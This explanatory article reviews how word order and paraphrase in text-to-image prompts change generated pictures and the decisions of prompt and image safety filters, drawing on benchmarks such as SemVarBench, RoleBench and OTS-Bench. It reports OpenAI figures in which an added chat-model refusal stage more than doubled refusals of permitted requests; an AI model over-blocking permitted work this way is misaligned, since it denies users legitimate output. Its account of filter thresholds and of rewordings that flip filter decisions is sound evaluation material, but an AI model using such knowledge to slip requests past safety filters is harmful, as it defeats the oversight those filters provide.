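# Word order and phrasing in text-to-image prompts: effects on the image and on safety filters

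## How does a prompt become an image, and where can it be blocked?

A text-to-image model is a computer program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A prompt can be five words, such as "a cat chasing a mouse", or a paragraph that specifies the setting, style and camera lens. People use these models through chat assistants, design software and programming interfaces. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its users make about 4 billion images a week, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026).

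Most commercial services also check requests. A prompt filter allows or blocks a request based on its text, before an image is generated, and an image filter allows or blocks the finished picture. Swapping two words in a prompt may therefore change the picture, the filter's decision, both or neither. Whether the result is an error depends on whether the swap changed the scene the prompt describes.

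### From words to numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. "Cat" is usually one token, but many other words are split into several. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a red cube", where "cube" becomes "cu" and "be". It estimates that the tokenizer of T5, a language model from Google, splits about 32% of the words in a large collection of image captions.

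The system also has to record each token's position. In "a cat chasing a mouse", "cat" is the second word and "mouse" the fifth, and in "a mouse chasing a cat" they are swapped. Without positions, both prompts are the same five words. A representation that records words but ignores their order is called a bag of words. Some networks avoid this by adding a position code to each token, others by taking the distance between tokens into account.

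The tokens and their positions then go into the text encoder, a network that turns them into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, one per token. These embeddings guide the image generator. The encoder uses an operation called attention to mix information between tokens, so the embedding of "cat" can differ depending on whether the cat is chasing or running away. Some encoders also produce a single embedding for the whole prompt.

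Generators differ in the encoder they use. OpenAI's CLIP consists of a text encoder and an image encoder trained together to predict which caption belongs to which picture. T5 was trained on text alone. Spingarn and colleagues trace a move from CLIP towards larger language models: Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5, FLUX.1 uses T5 plus one whole-prompt embedding from CLIP, and the version of FLUX.2 that they tested uses Qwen3, a general-purpose language model. In all of these, the developers used existing encoders and left them unchanged while training the generator. The encoders were not designed to track who chases whom in a picture, so how much of that information reaches the image has to be tested.

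### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion and FLUX are diffusion models: they start from random noise and remove it step by step under the guidance of the prompt. The work happens on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a decoder network turns into pixels at the end. One step of the process, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe it in *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), comes down to

$$z_{\text{next}} = a_t \,\bigl(z_t - b_t \, N(z_t, t, f(p))\bigr)$$

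Here $z_t$ is the latent with $t$ steps still to go, $z_{\text{next}}$ is the slightly cleaner latent that follows it, $f(p)$ is the embedding of the prompt $p$, and $N$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the latent. The factors $a_t$ and $b_t$ come from a schedule that the developers fix in advance. Each step estimates the noise, subtracts a portion of it and rescales the result. Some versions also add a little fresh noise at each step, and newer models use a different formula but follow the same plan. Because $N$ depends on the prompt, the prompt influences every step.

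Attention also links the text to the image. For each patch of the latent, the network scores how well the patch matches each token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix information from the tokens into the patch. A patch where a mouse is forming draws heavily on "mouse". This gets a cat and a mouse into the picture, but to settle which animal is behind and which is in front, the network also has to attach "chasing" to the cat as the chaser and to the mouse as the one being chased. Assigning each attribute or action to the right object is called role binding.

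During the first steps, noise hides everything except large shapes, so these steps mostly set the rough layout, such as one animal on the left and another on the right, both facing the same way. Later steps add fur, whiskers and shadows. If the early steps put the mouse behind the cat, later steps seldom swap them.

The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture on each run. A comparison of two wordings has to separate their effect from this variation. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) did this in *Not Safe for All*, a study of image safety systems and English dialects, by starting both prompts in each pair from the same noise.

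Some image generators don't use diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described the company's image generator at the time as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0, a successor from April 2026, uses diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid. The account above holds for open models, whose inner workings researchers can inspect, but it may or may not hold for ChatGPT.

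### Where a request can be stopped

The crudest check, a word list, tests whether the prompt contains any banned words or phrases.

A text classifier is a network trained on prompts labeled, for example, "safe" or "toxic". It receives the whole prompt and returns a score, and the service blocks the request if the score passes a threshold. Kim and colleagues tested an open-source classifier, which they call NSFW-T, with a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested OpenAI's Moderation API, which returns a separate score for each category of harm. A large language model can do the same job by taking the prompt together with a written policy and returning a verdict.

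Other filters compare embeddings. The filter receives the embedding of the prompt, measures its similarity to the stored embeddings of forbidden concepts, and blocks the request if any similarity is too high. With $C$ for the set of forbidden concepts, $S$ for the similarity measure and $\tau$ for the threshold, the rule is to block when

$$\max_{c \in C} S(f(p), f(c)) > \tau$$

LatentGuard, the filter of this type in Kim and colleagues' study, has a default threshold of 9.0131. Each filter has its own scale, so scores from different filters are not comparable. The design rests on the assumption, spelled out by Zhang and colleagues, that prompts with similar meanings should have embeddings that lie close together. To the extent that this is true, a harmless change of wording moves the embedding only a little, but even a small shift can move a prompt across the threshold if it is already close.

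A language model may also rewrite the prompt before generation, so that the generator receives the new text instead of the user's. A service could use this step to remove a forbidden detail, but Google and OpenAI present it as a way to improve quality. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a tool that adds detail to prompts for Imagen, Google's earlier family of image models, and that was on by default for several versions. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a chat model that calls the image tool revises the prompt "for improved performance".

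In that guide's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves open which animal wears the scarf. In the revised prompt, a separate sentence puts the scarf on the otter. A rewriter can therefore settle role binding before the image generator receives the prompt, so a test that varies the user's word order measures the rewriter and the generator together.

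The image filter comes last. It receives the finished image and returns a score or a verdict. If a filter receives only the image, the prompt's wording can affect the result only by changing the image. Kim and colleagues used two image filters. One gives a single toxicity score, and the other gives separate scores for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. With the second filter, they counted an image as toxic if any of the five scores exceeded 0.5.

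Some defences alter the image instead of deciding whether to block it. Safe Latent Diffusion, another system in the same study, steers the denoising away from harmful concepts as the image forms. Zhang and colleagues propose finding the harmful region of an image and editing only that region. With such systems, a change of wording can alter the image the user gets even though nothing is blocked.

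### What the makers say about their own stages

Current services combine several of these checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the sequence for Images 2.5, which the company followed with Images 2.6 in November. Language-model checks first compare the request with the policy and can refuse it. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all text and images before they reach the generator, and then examines the finished image. At least the first stage is recent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, published five months earlier, safety classifiers did that work in Images 2.0.

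OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it wrote to produce forbidden images. With the more capable of its two Images 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, 21.9% led to an unsafe result that the filters blocked, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that would have reached the user. Results varied widely by subject. For sexual content, the filters blocked 89.1% and only 10.4% came out safe, while for political content 90.4% came out safe. OpenAI does not divide the blocks by stage or give a rate of wrongful refusals. It also used a fixed set of prompts, so the figures don't show how changes in phrasing affect the results.

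OpenAI (2025) did publish a rate of wrongful refusals for the 2025 model. It reran thousands of adversarial conversations, first with only the prompt and image filters active and then with the chat model also free to refuse. Letting the chat model refuse raised the share of results without a policy violation from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the score for not refusing permitted requests from 94.1% to 85.6%. By this measure, the added stage more than doubled over-blocking, the refusal of requests that the policy permits.

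Google Cloud's documentation for image generation with Gemini makes similar distinctions. The model may refuse in text, a safety filter may block the prompt, or a safety filter may block the image, and the response indicates which of these happened. Violence, hate and sexual content have separate safety codes for prompts and images. Dangerous content, personal information, toxic language and vulgar language have codes only for prompts, so a decision under one of those four codes is based on the text alone. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service also distinguishes between a harmful prompt, for which the service generates nothing, and a finished image that the filter withholds.

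Outsiders learn only part of this from a blocked request. OpenAI's interface can report whether the block came at the input or the output stage, along with a broad category such as "violence", but not the scores. Error messages can also be misleading. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* reproduces a message that attributes the block to "sensitive words" in the prompt, which sounds like a word list. But the same page describes safety categories with confidence scores, available to developers, and such scores typically come from a classifier. The message also suggests rephrasing, so some people who reword a blocked prompt are following the instructions they were given. Google closed access to Imagen on 30 June 2026, according to notes for programmers on cljdoc.

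### Kinds of rewording and the four cases

A meaning-preserving reordering changes the word order but not the scene described, as when "a cat and a dog" becomes "a dog and a cat". A meaning-changing reordering uses the same words to describe a different scene, as when "a cat chasing a mouse" becomes "a mouse chasing a cat". Spingarn and colleagues give the example of "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box".

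A paraphrase describes the same scene in different words, often in a different order. For example, "a mouse with a cat in pursuit" names the mouse first, but the cat is still chasing the mouse. Distinguishing paraphrase from reordering matters because when a filter's decision changes after a paraphrase, the cause may be the new words rather than their order.

For any two versions of a prompt, the scene either stays the same or changes, and so does the decision. That gives four cases.

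| | The decision stays | The decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The scene stays** | Consistent, though both decisions may be wrong | One of the two decisions is wrong |
| **The scene changes** | Correct if the policy treats both scenes alike and the filter follows it | Correct if the policy permits one scene, forbids the other, and the filter blocks the forbidden one |

Only the top right cell is an error under any policy. A policy on images concerns what they show, so two prompts that describe the same scene must get the same decision. If the filter allows one and blocks the other, it has either let a forbidden request through or blocked a permitted one. We can identify this error without judging whether the scene is acceptable, but we need that judgment to know which decision to correct.

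Kim and colleagues took a prompt for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it and had a language model paraphrase it in African American Vernacular English, rather than just reorder the words. The NSFW-T score rose from 0.07 to 0.69, crossing the threshold of 0.5. Neither version is objectionable, so this decision flip (two versions of a prompt getting different decisions) is a case of over-blocking.

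When reordering a prompt's words changes the scene, a filter may be right to change its decision. Suppose a children's picture service forbids images of people hurting animals. Its filter should allow "a dog biting a man" and block "a man biting a dog", although the words are identical. If it allows both, it has missed a forbidden request. The same rule permits both "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat", so the filter should allow both.

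Making the same decision for every word order does little to show that a filter works well. A word list that bans "shooting" will block "a photographer shooting a wedding" in any order, even though the prompt is harmless. A filter that ignores order will rightly treat "a cat and a dog" the same as "a dog and a cat", but it will also treat "a man bites a dog" the same as "a dog bites a man", even though those prompts describe different scenes.

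The measured effect of wording also depends on which filter's decisions are counted. The prompt filter can block one wording and pass another, but the user gets no image either way if the image filter blocks the second. The image filter can also decide differently on the same prompt because new starting noise produces a different picture, and that difference is not due to the wording.

The scheme assumes that each prompt describes one scene, but some prompts can be read as describing either of two. In the otter example, the scarf could belong to either animal. Moving "with an orange scarf" next to the cat removes the ambiguity by ruling out one reading. If a policy treated the two readings differently, a filter could defensibly block the ambiguous version and allow the clear one. Someone therefore has to determine how people would understand both versions before counting the different decisions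 as an error.

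## Does the picture change when word order changes the meaning?

"A cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat" describe different scenes, but image generators in 2024 often drew the same scene for both, usually the more familiar one. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, tested 13 generators for this problem with a benchmark called SemVarBench. The best two scored about 0.2, on a scale where an ideal generator can reach 1.

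### Three sentences per sample

SemVarBench is based on Winoground, a test for models that match pictures with captions. Winoground has 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird", and the model has to match each caption with the right picture. Zhu and colleagues took the 171 pairs that suited image generation, turned them into sentence templates, and had the language model GPT-3.5 fill the templates with new people, animals and objects.

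Each sample consists of three sentences. The anchor might be "an old person kisses a young person". The meaning-changing version, "a young person kisses an old person", swaps the roles. The meaning-preserving version, "a young person is kissed by an old person", is a control, because almost any change of wording alters the picture a little. If a generator processes the meaning of the sentence correctly, its picture should change much more when the roles swap than when only the wording changes.

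The meaning-preserving version is a demanding control because its wording usually differs more from the anchor than the meaning-changing version's does. Many sentences have no "and" around which to swap two phrases, so Zhu and colleagues also allowed passive constructions and light rewording. The edit distance from the anchor, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into another, averages 32 for the meaning-preserving version and 13 for the meaning-changing one. A generator that reacts to surface wording therefore scores lower, and some of that loss reflects paraphrase rather than word order.

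A language model and then human annotators removed sentences that were unclear or impossible to draw, which left 11,454 samples. The paper reports a test set of 648 samples in some places and 684 in others. It also reports two sizes for the training set, so both test set figures fit the total, but its count of generated images uses 684.

The test set is also deliberately hard, because Zhu and colleagues favoured samples on which leading generators, including DALL-E 3, had produced poorly matching pictures. A model that scores 0.2 on it would probably score higher on everyday prompts.

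### How the score works

The score is computed from the ratings of a judge, a language model that can also read images. The judge receives a sentence $T$ and a picture $I$ and awards up to 50 points for the objects and up to 50 for the relations between them. Dividing the total by 100 gives an alignment score $S(T, I)$ between 0 and 1.

Let $T_a$ be the anchor sentence and $I_a$ the picture the generator drew from it, and let $T'$ and $I'$ be another version of the sentence and its picture. The variation between the two pictures is

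$$\gamma(T') = |S(T_a, I') - S(T_a, I_a)| + |S(T', I') - S(T', I_a)|$$

The part before the plus sign is the difference in how well the two pictures fit the anchor sentence. The part after it is the difference in how well they fit the other version. If both pictures contain the right objects and only the relations differ, each part can reach 0.5, so $\gamma$ can reach 1. Zhu and colleagues compute $\gamma$ once for the meaning-changing version and once for the meaning-preserving version, and subtract:

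$$\kappa = \gamma(T_{\text{changed}}) - \gamma(T_{\text{same}})$$

One of their examples uses DALL-E 3, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The anchor is "At the park, few benches and many trees", and the meaning-changing version has few trees and many benches. The anchor sentence scored 0.93 with its own picture and 0.65 with the other one, a difference of 0.28. The meaning-changing sentence scored 0.60 with both pictures, a difference of zero, so $\gamma$ is 0.28. For the harmless version, "many trees and few benches", $\gamma$ is 0.01, which gives $\kappa = 0.27$. DALL-E 3 changed the picture when the meaning changed, but the new picture fitted the new prompt no better than the old picture did.

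Averages over the test set, with GPT-4o as the judge, look like this for seven of the generators:

| Generator | Alignment | Variation, meaning changed | Variation, meaning kept | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
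| DALL-E 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.34 minus 0.33 gives 0.01, as printed. For Ideogram 2, 0.46 minus 0.27 gives 0.19, but the paper prints 0.20. Subtracting before rounding can produce this mismatch. For example, 0.464 minus 0.266 is 0.198, and those three numbers round to 0.46, 0.27 and 0.20.

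Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures changed about as much when a rewording kept the sentence's meaning as when it changed the meaning. Some of that variation comes from the random starting noise, because Zhu and colleagues generated only one picture per sentence. But the noise should add about equally to both variation columns, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect.

The scores also depend on the judge. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, the two leading generators scored only about 0.1. When three human raters scored a sample of 80 triples, the results were 0.19 for both leaders, 0.03 for DALL-E 3 and −0.12 for Midjourney V6. For CogView-3-Plus, the human scores had a correlation of 0.54 with GPT-4o's scores but only 0.27 with Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The judges can separate weak generators from strong ones, but their scores for single prompts are not very reliable.

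### Why a high alignment score can hide the failure

DALL-E 3 has the highest alignment in the table, 0.82, but a $\kappa$ of only 0.13. A generator can score well on alignment even if it ignores word order. For example, it might draw a cat chasing a mouse for all three of the prompts "a cat chasing a mouse", "a mouse chasing a cat" and "a mouse with a cat in pursuit". An ideal judge would give full marks to the first and third pictures, and 0.5 to the second because it shows both animals. The average would be 0.83, slightly higher than DALL-E 3's, even though the picture never changed and $\kappa$ is zero.

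The effect score also has a weakness. It measures whether the pictures change with the meaning, but the absolute values in its formula discard the direction of the change. Zhu and colleagues point out that a generator that always drew oranges blue and bananas green could still do well on $\kappa$. By the same logic, so could a generator that always swapped the chaser and the chased. The two scores therefore need to be read together.

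### Colours are easier than relations

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Ideogram 2 averaged 0.07 on relations, 0.13 on comparisons such as size and height, and 0.19 on attribute values such as colour, texture and age. On colour alone it scored 0.37, the highest of any generator tested. A typical colour prompt is "a man in a purple shirt is carrying a brown suitcase", and the meaning-changing version swaps purple and brown.

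Progress between generators is also clearest for colour, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.09 and FLUX.1 scored 0.35. On absolute location, such as which toy is on the bed and which is on the shelf, FLUX.1 scored −0.03, no better than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The scores behind the average for relations vary by type of relation and by model. Ideogram 2 scored 0.29 on interactions, which include who kisses whom, but −0.02 on direction, as in a boy jumping away from the fence and towards the river. These figures are rough because there were only 43 interaction samples and 33 direction samples. CogView-3-Plus scored about the same as Ideogram 2 overall, but only 0.07 on interactions.

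### Training on reordered prompts

Zhu and colleagues also tried to teach the distinction to Stable Diffusion XL. They used pictures the model had generated for prompts in the training set, and kept the 327 triples in which each picture clearly fitted its own sentence better than the one with the other meaning. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on matching sentences and pictures. Direct preference optimization (DPO) paired each sentence with a matching picture to prefer and a mismatched one to avoid. They applied each method separately to the image network and to the text encoder.

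The table shows two of the four combinations. Each cell gives the variation when the meaning changes, the variation when it stays the same, and $\kappa$, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Category | Before training | Supervised, image network | DPO, text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.33, 0.25, 0.08 | 0.38, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.47, 0.29, 0.18 |
| Absolute location | 0.29, 0.34, −0.05 | 0.34, 0.32, 0.02 | 0.33, 0.39, −0.07 |
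| Height | 0.34, 0.23, 0.10 | 0.33, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.40, 0.53, −0.13 |
| Direction | 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.24, 0.23, 0.01 | 0.29, 0.27, 0.01 |

Results for colour prompts improved with every method. In the other categories, the model mostly became more sensitive to any reordering, whether or not the meaning changed. Across all four methods and four categories, variation under changed meaning rose in 13 of 16 cases, and variation under unchanged meaning also rose in 13, but the net score rose in only six. The most extreme case was preference training of the text encoder on height prompts, after which harmless rewording changed the picture more than a change of meaning did.

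The amount of data probably matters. Zhu and colleagues had about 4,400 candidate samples for colour and 1,700 for absolute location, but only 200 for height and 300 for direction. Loosening the quality filter to admit more examples didn't fix the poor results for height or direction.

Average alignment could again be misleading. In one set of direction pictures, the average rose from 0.786 to 0.798 after training, but only because alignment for the anchor sentences rose from 0.768 to 0.841. Alignment for both reordered versions fell, and $\kappa$ dropped from 0.046 to −0.04.

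### Who chases whom

Zhu and colleagues had DALL-E 3 and CogView-3-Plus each draw 30 pictures of "a dog chasing a cat" and 30 of "a cat chasing a dog", then checked them by hand. A picture counted as correct only if both animals were running the same way with the chaser behind. DALL-E 3 got the dog chasing the cat right 21 times and the cat chasing the dog 4 times. CogView-3-Plus got 8 and 0 right, despite sharing the best overall score on SemVarBench. In 18 of its 30 pictures for "a cat chasing a dog", the dog was chasing the cat. That prompt is less common but not absurd, since cats do sometimes chase dogs.

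One explanation is that training data contain far more pictures of one direction than of the other. To test this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on 80 pictures of a dog chasing a cat and 80 of a cat chasing a dog, then tried pairs that weren't in the fine-tuning set. The model got "a mouse chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a mouse" right 3 times each out of 30. For a bull and a man, the counts were 4 and 5. In a related run, they fine-tuned the model on a cat and a mouse in both directions, but it still produced only 10 and 14 correct pictures out of 30 for those two prompts. They concluded that the core problem is a failure to understand the relation, not an imbalance in the data.

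The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Balancing the 160 extra pictures leaves any imbalance in the millions the model had already seen. Stable Diffusion XL is also poorly suited to the question, because before the extra training it seldom drew a chase at all, so few of its images could show the roles reversed. Most of its failures were missing animals, animals running in different directions, or animals that ignored each other.

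Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue for the data explanation. They observed that generators fail at "mouse chasing cat" but succeed at "mouse chasing boy", which is also a rare scene, so generators can evidently depict a mouse as the chaser. They argue that "mouse chasing cat" fails because "cat chasing mouse" is so common that it displaces the reverse.

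RoleBench, the study's test, covers ten actions, including riding, feeding and carrying, each in a familiar and an unfamiliar direction. An automatic measure scores how well each picture fits the prompt and the same prompt with the roles reversed. The bias is the reversed prompt's score minus the original prompt's score, so a positive number means the picture fits the reversed prompt better. On unfamiliar prompts, all five generators in the study had a positive bias, from 10.1 points for AuraFlow2 to 23.1 for Stable Diffusion XL. DALL-E 3's pictures scored 68.9 for the scene in the prompt and 84.9 for its reverse.

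Stable Diffusion XL's bias was −26.3 on familiar prompts and 23.1 on unfamiliar ones. This is close to the pattern for a generator that ignored the roles and always drew the familiar scene, whose two scores would be equal in size and opposite in sign. AuraFlow2, with scores of −23.6 and 10.1, was more sensitive to who was doing what.

Malakouti and Kovashka then trained Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of intermediate scenes, such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat, but none of a mouse chasing a cat. The bias on unfamiliar prompts fell from 23.1 to 7.9. Training on DALL-E 3's pictures for both directions only brought it down to 14.7, partly because many of the pictures for the unfamiliar direction were reversed. The result supports their account, but most of the improvement came from the score for the reversed scene, which fell from 79.7 to 65.8. The score for the requested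 scene rose only from 56.6 to 57.9, so by this measure the model got better at avoiding the wrong scene but not much better at drawing the right one.

Human raters found the same weakness in DALL-E 3. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that it beat DALL-E 2 on every relation they tested. But when they reversed the subject and object in 30 prompts, turning "a tiger chasing a rabbit" into "a rabbit chasing a tiger", the share of raters who accepted the pictures fell significantly. The drop was large for "chasing", "on" and "in", and almost absent for "near" and "touching", where swapping the two objects doesn't change the meaning. To prevent OpenAI's prompt rewriter from affecting the results, they repeated each request until the service used their exact words.

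They also checked whether implausible sentences did worse, using a language model to estimate how likely each sentence was. The correlation was only 0.09, so either rarity explains little of the failure, or a sentence's likelihood is a poor measure of how often its scene appears in pictures.

In the same study, reversing the roles led to new policy warnings from the filters, and Fu and colleagues had to revise 15 prompts, eight of which had needed no changes in their original order. Either the reversed sentence or the picture it produced could have triggered a warning.

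### What has improved since 2024

Some tests now treat role reversal as a separate problem. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a catalogue of generator failures, has a category called "opposite", with "a unicorn riding a man" as an example. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) describes a related error in which generators swap the characters' actions, and uses its OTS-Bench test to trace the swaps to which character the prompt mentions first. However, the counts of reversed chases above come from generators released in 2023 and 2024, and the results for newer ones mostly concern related skills.

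Generators have improved most clearly at placing objects. GenEval, a widely used test, checks whether a picture has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports a position score of 0.85 for its generator, against 0.22 for FLUX.1. That should help with roles, because position was the detail most skewed towards the reversed scene in Malakouti and Kovashka's tests. Correct positions alone don't show who is chasing whom, though, because a mouse behind a cat must also face the right way and be running.

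Checking and redrawing the picture also helps. The system in *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) uses a vision-language model to review and revise pictures from the generator Qwen-Image-2512. It scored 98.4% on GenEval, compared with 74.0% for the generator alone. On a harder successor to GenEval, the system needed an average of 2.62 pictures per prompt.

Scores this high are less and less useful for finding what generators still get wrong. *EPIC* (2026) re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval's automatic evaluator had marked as failures, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them, or 83.7%, to be correct. Many of the remaining errors on that test therefore seem to be the evaluator's. GenEval also has no category for who does what to whom, so a generator could score almost perfectly and still reverse who is chasing whom.

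Evidence that bears more directly on role binding is scarcer and more mixed. Spingarn and colleagues show that recent generators can correctly draw some pairs of prompts that use the same words in a different order, even from simplified embeddings. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) includes a prompt for a rabbit as the magician. Of 11 existing models, only FLUX.1 drew a rabbit magician, while the others drew a human one. The paper's own system also succeeded, after a language model had spelled out each character's role, but this is a single prompt. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a broader test, ranks OpenAI's GPT Image 2 first in all five of its main areas, but finds that the generators it tested are still weak at drawing contact between characters or objects.

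It is possible to generate pictures with controlled roles. *ROLECUE* (2026) contains 192 generated images of a person in a red shirt and a person in a blue shirt, covering 12 actions such as chasing, feeding and carrying, with each person in either role. Human validators confirmed the roles in all 192. Because this is a finished test set, it doesn't show how often the generator succeeds. Two people in coloured shirts also don't suggest a familiar scene, as a cat and a mouse do. *ROLECUE* tests whether vision-language models can tell who is doing what to whom, and such models judge the images in most of these tests.

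## Does the picture change when only the order of mention changes?

Neither "a cat and a dog" nor "a dog and a cat" specifies which animal stands on the left. On SemVarBench, harmless rewordings changed the pictures, but the score didn't show how. For two objects side by side, much of the change is in position, because most generators put the first-mentioned object on the left. *Order Is Not Layout* calls this tendency order-to-space bias and found it in all nine generators it tested.

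A swapped layout is usually harmless because either layout fits the prompt. It becomes an error when something else fixes the positions, as on a clock face, or when the order of mention also determines which animal does what.

### Older generators often left out the second object

In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early observation that the order of mention can affect which objects appear in the image. They filled the template "A photo of A, B and C" with a cat, a pistol and clogs in different orders, which people would take to mean the same thing. They suggested that a text encoder such as CLIP may associate different orders with different meanings, but they showed only example pictures and did not measure how often the effect occurs.

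Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) measured an effect of word order in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*. They ran 400 prompts such as "a lion and an elephant" through Stable Diffusion 1.4, then repeated each one with the animals in the opposite order and the same starting noise.

| What the picture showed | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals | 12.25% | 11.75% |
| Only the animal mentioned first | 46.00% | 47.00% |
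| Only the animal mentioned second | 20.00% | 21.75% |
| A blend of the two | 20.25% | 18.75% |
| Neither animal | 1.50% | 0.75% |

The animal mentioned first was more than twice as likely to appear alone as the animal mentioned second, whichever animal came first. The counts are approximate because they come from an automatic detector that matched human labels on 81% of images, but the gap is far too large for detector errors to explain. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the text encoder, where each token receives information only from the tokens before it.

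### First in the prompt, left in the picture

OTS-Bench, the test in *Order Is Not Layout*, has 4,300 cases, 2,100 for generating a new picture and 2,200 for editing an existing one. The cases combine 138 people, animals and objects with 172 actions and states.

The largest group has 1,700 prompts that don't specify position, such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, checks whether both subjects appear side by side and records which one is on the left. The test discards pictures in which a subject is missing or the layout is unclear.

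Let $N_L$ be the number of remaining pictures with the first-mentioned subject on the left, and $N_R$ the number with it on the right. The homogenization score is

$$H = 100 \cdot \left| \frac{N_L - N_R}{N_L + N_R} \right|$$

A generator that uses both layouts equally often scores 0, and one that always uses the same layout scores 100. Qwen-Image scored 91.6, so about 96% of its valid pictures had one layout and 4% had the other (95.8 minus 4.2 is 91.6). Even the lowest score, 52.6 for Stable Diffusion XL, means a split of 76% to 24%.

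The score uses an absolute value, so a generator that always put the first subject on the right would also score 100. A separate set of 400 prompts shows which side the generators put the first subject on more often, using pairs whose positions are fixed in the real world. On a standard clock face, for example, the 9 is on the left and the 3 is on the right. The prompt "digit 9 and digit 3 on a standard clock face" mentions them from left to right, while "digit 3 and digit 9" reverses the order but describes the same clock.

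| Generator | Homogenization | Share with the more common layout | Correct, order matches the real layout | Correct, order conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 52.6 | 76.3% | 83.3% | 23.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 84.2 | 92.1% | 84.8% | 21.1% |
| FLUX-dev | 88.8 | 94.4% | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 91.6 | 95.8% | 81.8% | 28.2% |
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4 | 85.2% | 87.7% | 18.2% |
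| Midjourney v7 | 86.8 | 93.4% | 90.2% | 21.7% |
| Kling-v2 | 77.2 | 88.6% | 93.6% | 14.1% |
| GPT-Image | 86.4 | 93.2% | 79.5% | 15.3% |
| Nano Banana | 81.0 | 90.5% | 93.2% | 17.6% |

When the order of mention matched the real layout, the generators were right 79.5% to 93.6% of the time. When it conflicted, they were right only 14.1% to 28.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The high scores in the matching condition are weak evidence that the generators use knowledge of the real layout. Suppose a generator had no information about what a clock looks like but put the first item on the left in 85% of its pictures. It would be right 85% of the time when the order of mention matches the real layout and 15% of the time when it conflicts, for a total of 100%. The totals for the nine real generators range from 95% to 112%, so knowledge of the real layout made little difference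 on these prompts.

However, the language-model agents that proposed and reviewed the pairs used, as one of their criteria, whether a prompt would trigger this type of error. People then verified that each pair had a left-right layout. The low scores therefore come from hard cases in areas such as keyboards, vehicle controls and maps, and a generator would probably do better on a random sample of requests.

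The exact figures also call for some caution, because the sample used to check the AI judge doesn't fit the main results. Experts labelled 2,400 pictures, about a tenth of them as invalid. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The study describes the pictures as a uniform sample from all nine generators, yet the judge's labels for them give a homogenization score of 94.2, higher than for any single generator, and an accuracy of 12.5% on conflicting prompts, lower than for any of them. The human labels give 90.3 and 9.2%, which confirms a strong bias in the sample but doesn't explain the mismatch.

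All nine generators date from 2025 or earlier, and the results cover only two subjects side by side. *Order Is Not Layout* leaves scenes with three or more subjects, and video, to later work.

### Naming the side doesn't always help

Stating the positions in the prompt does not always overcome the bias. *Order Is Not Layout* shows an example in which the prompt asked for a knife on the right and a fork on the left, but the picture reversed them. The study does not report how often such prompts fail.

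Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, tests the effect of mention order in a small generator called GoT-R1-1B. Before drawing, the generator writes a plan that lists each object and the coordinates of its box, so a program can check whether the plan matches the prompt. Gonuguntla described each layout in two ways, such as "a cat on the left of a dog" and "a dog on the right of a cat", and compared the plans.

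With "left", 98% of the plans were correct, but with "right" only about 54% were, although the layouts were the same. The vertical gap was smaller, with 88% to 90% correct for "top" and 74% to 78% for "bottom". A planner that tends to put the first-mentioned object at the top left would produce this pattern, because that tendency fits "a cat on the left of a dog" but conflicts with "a dog on the right of a cat".

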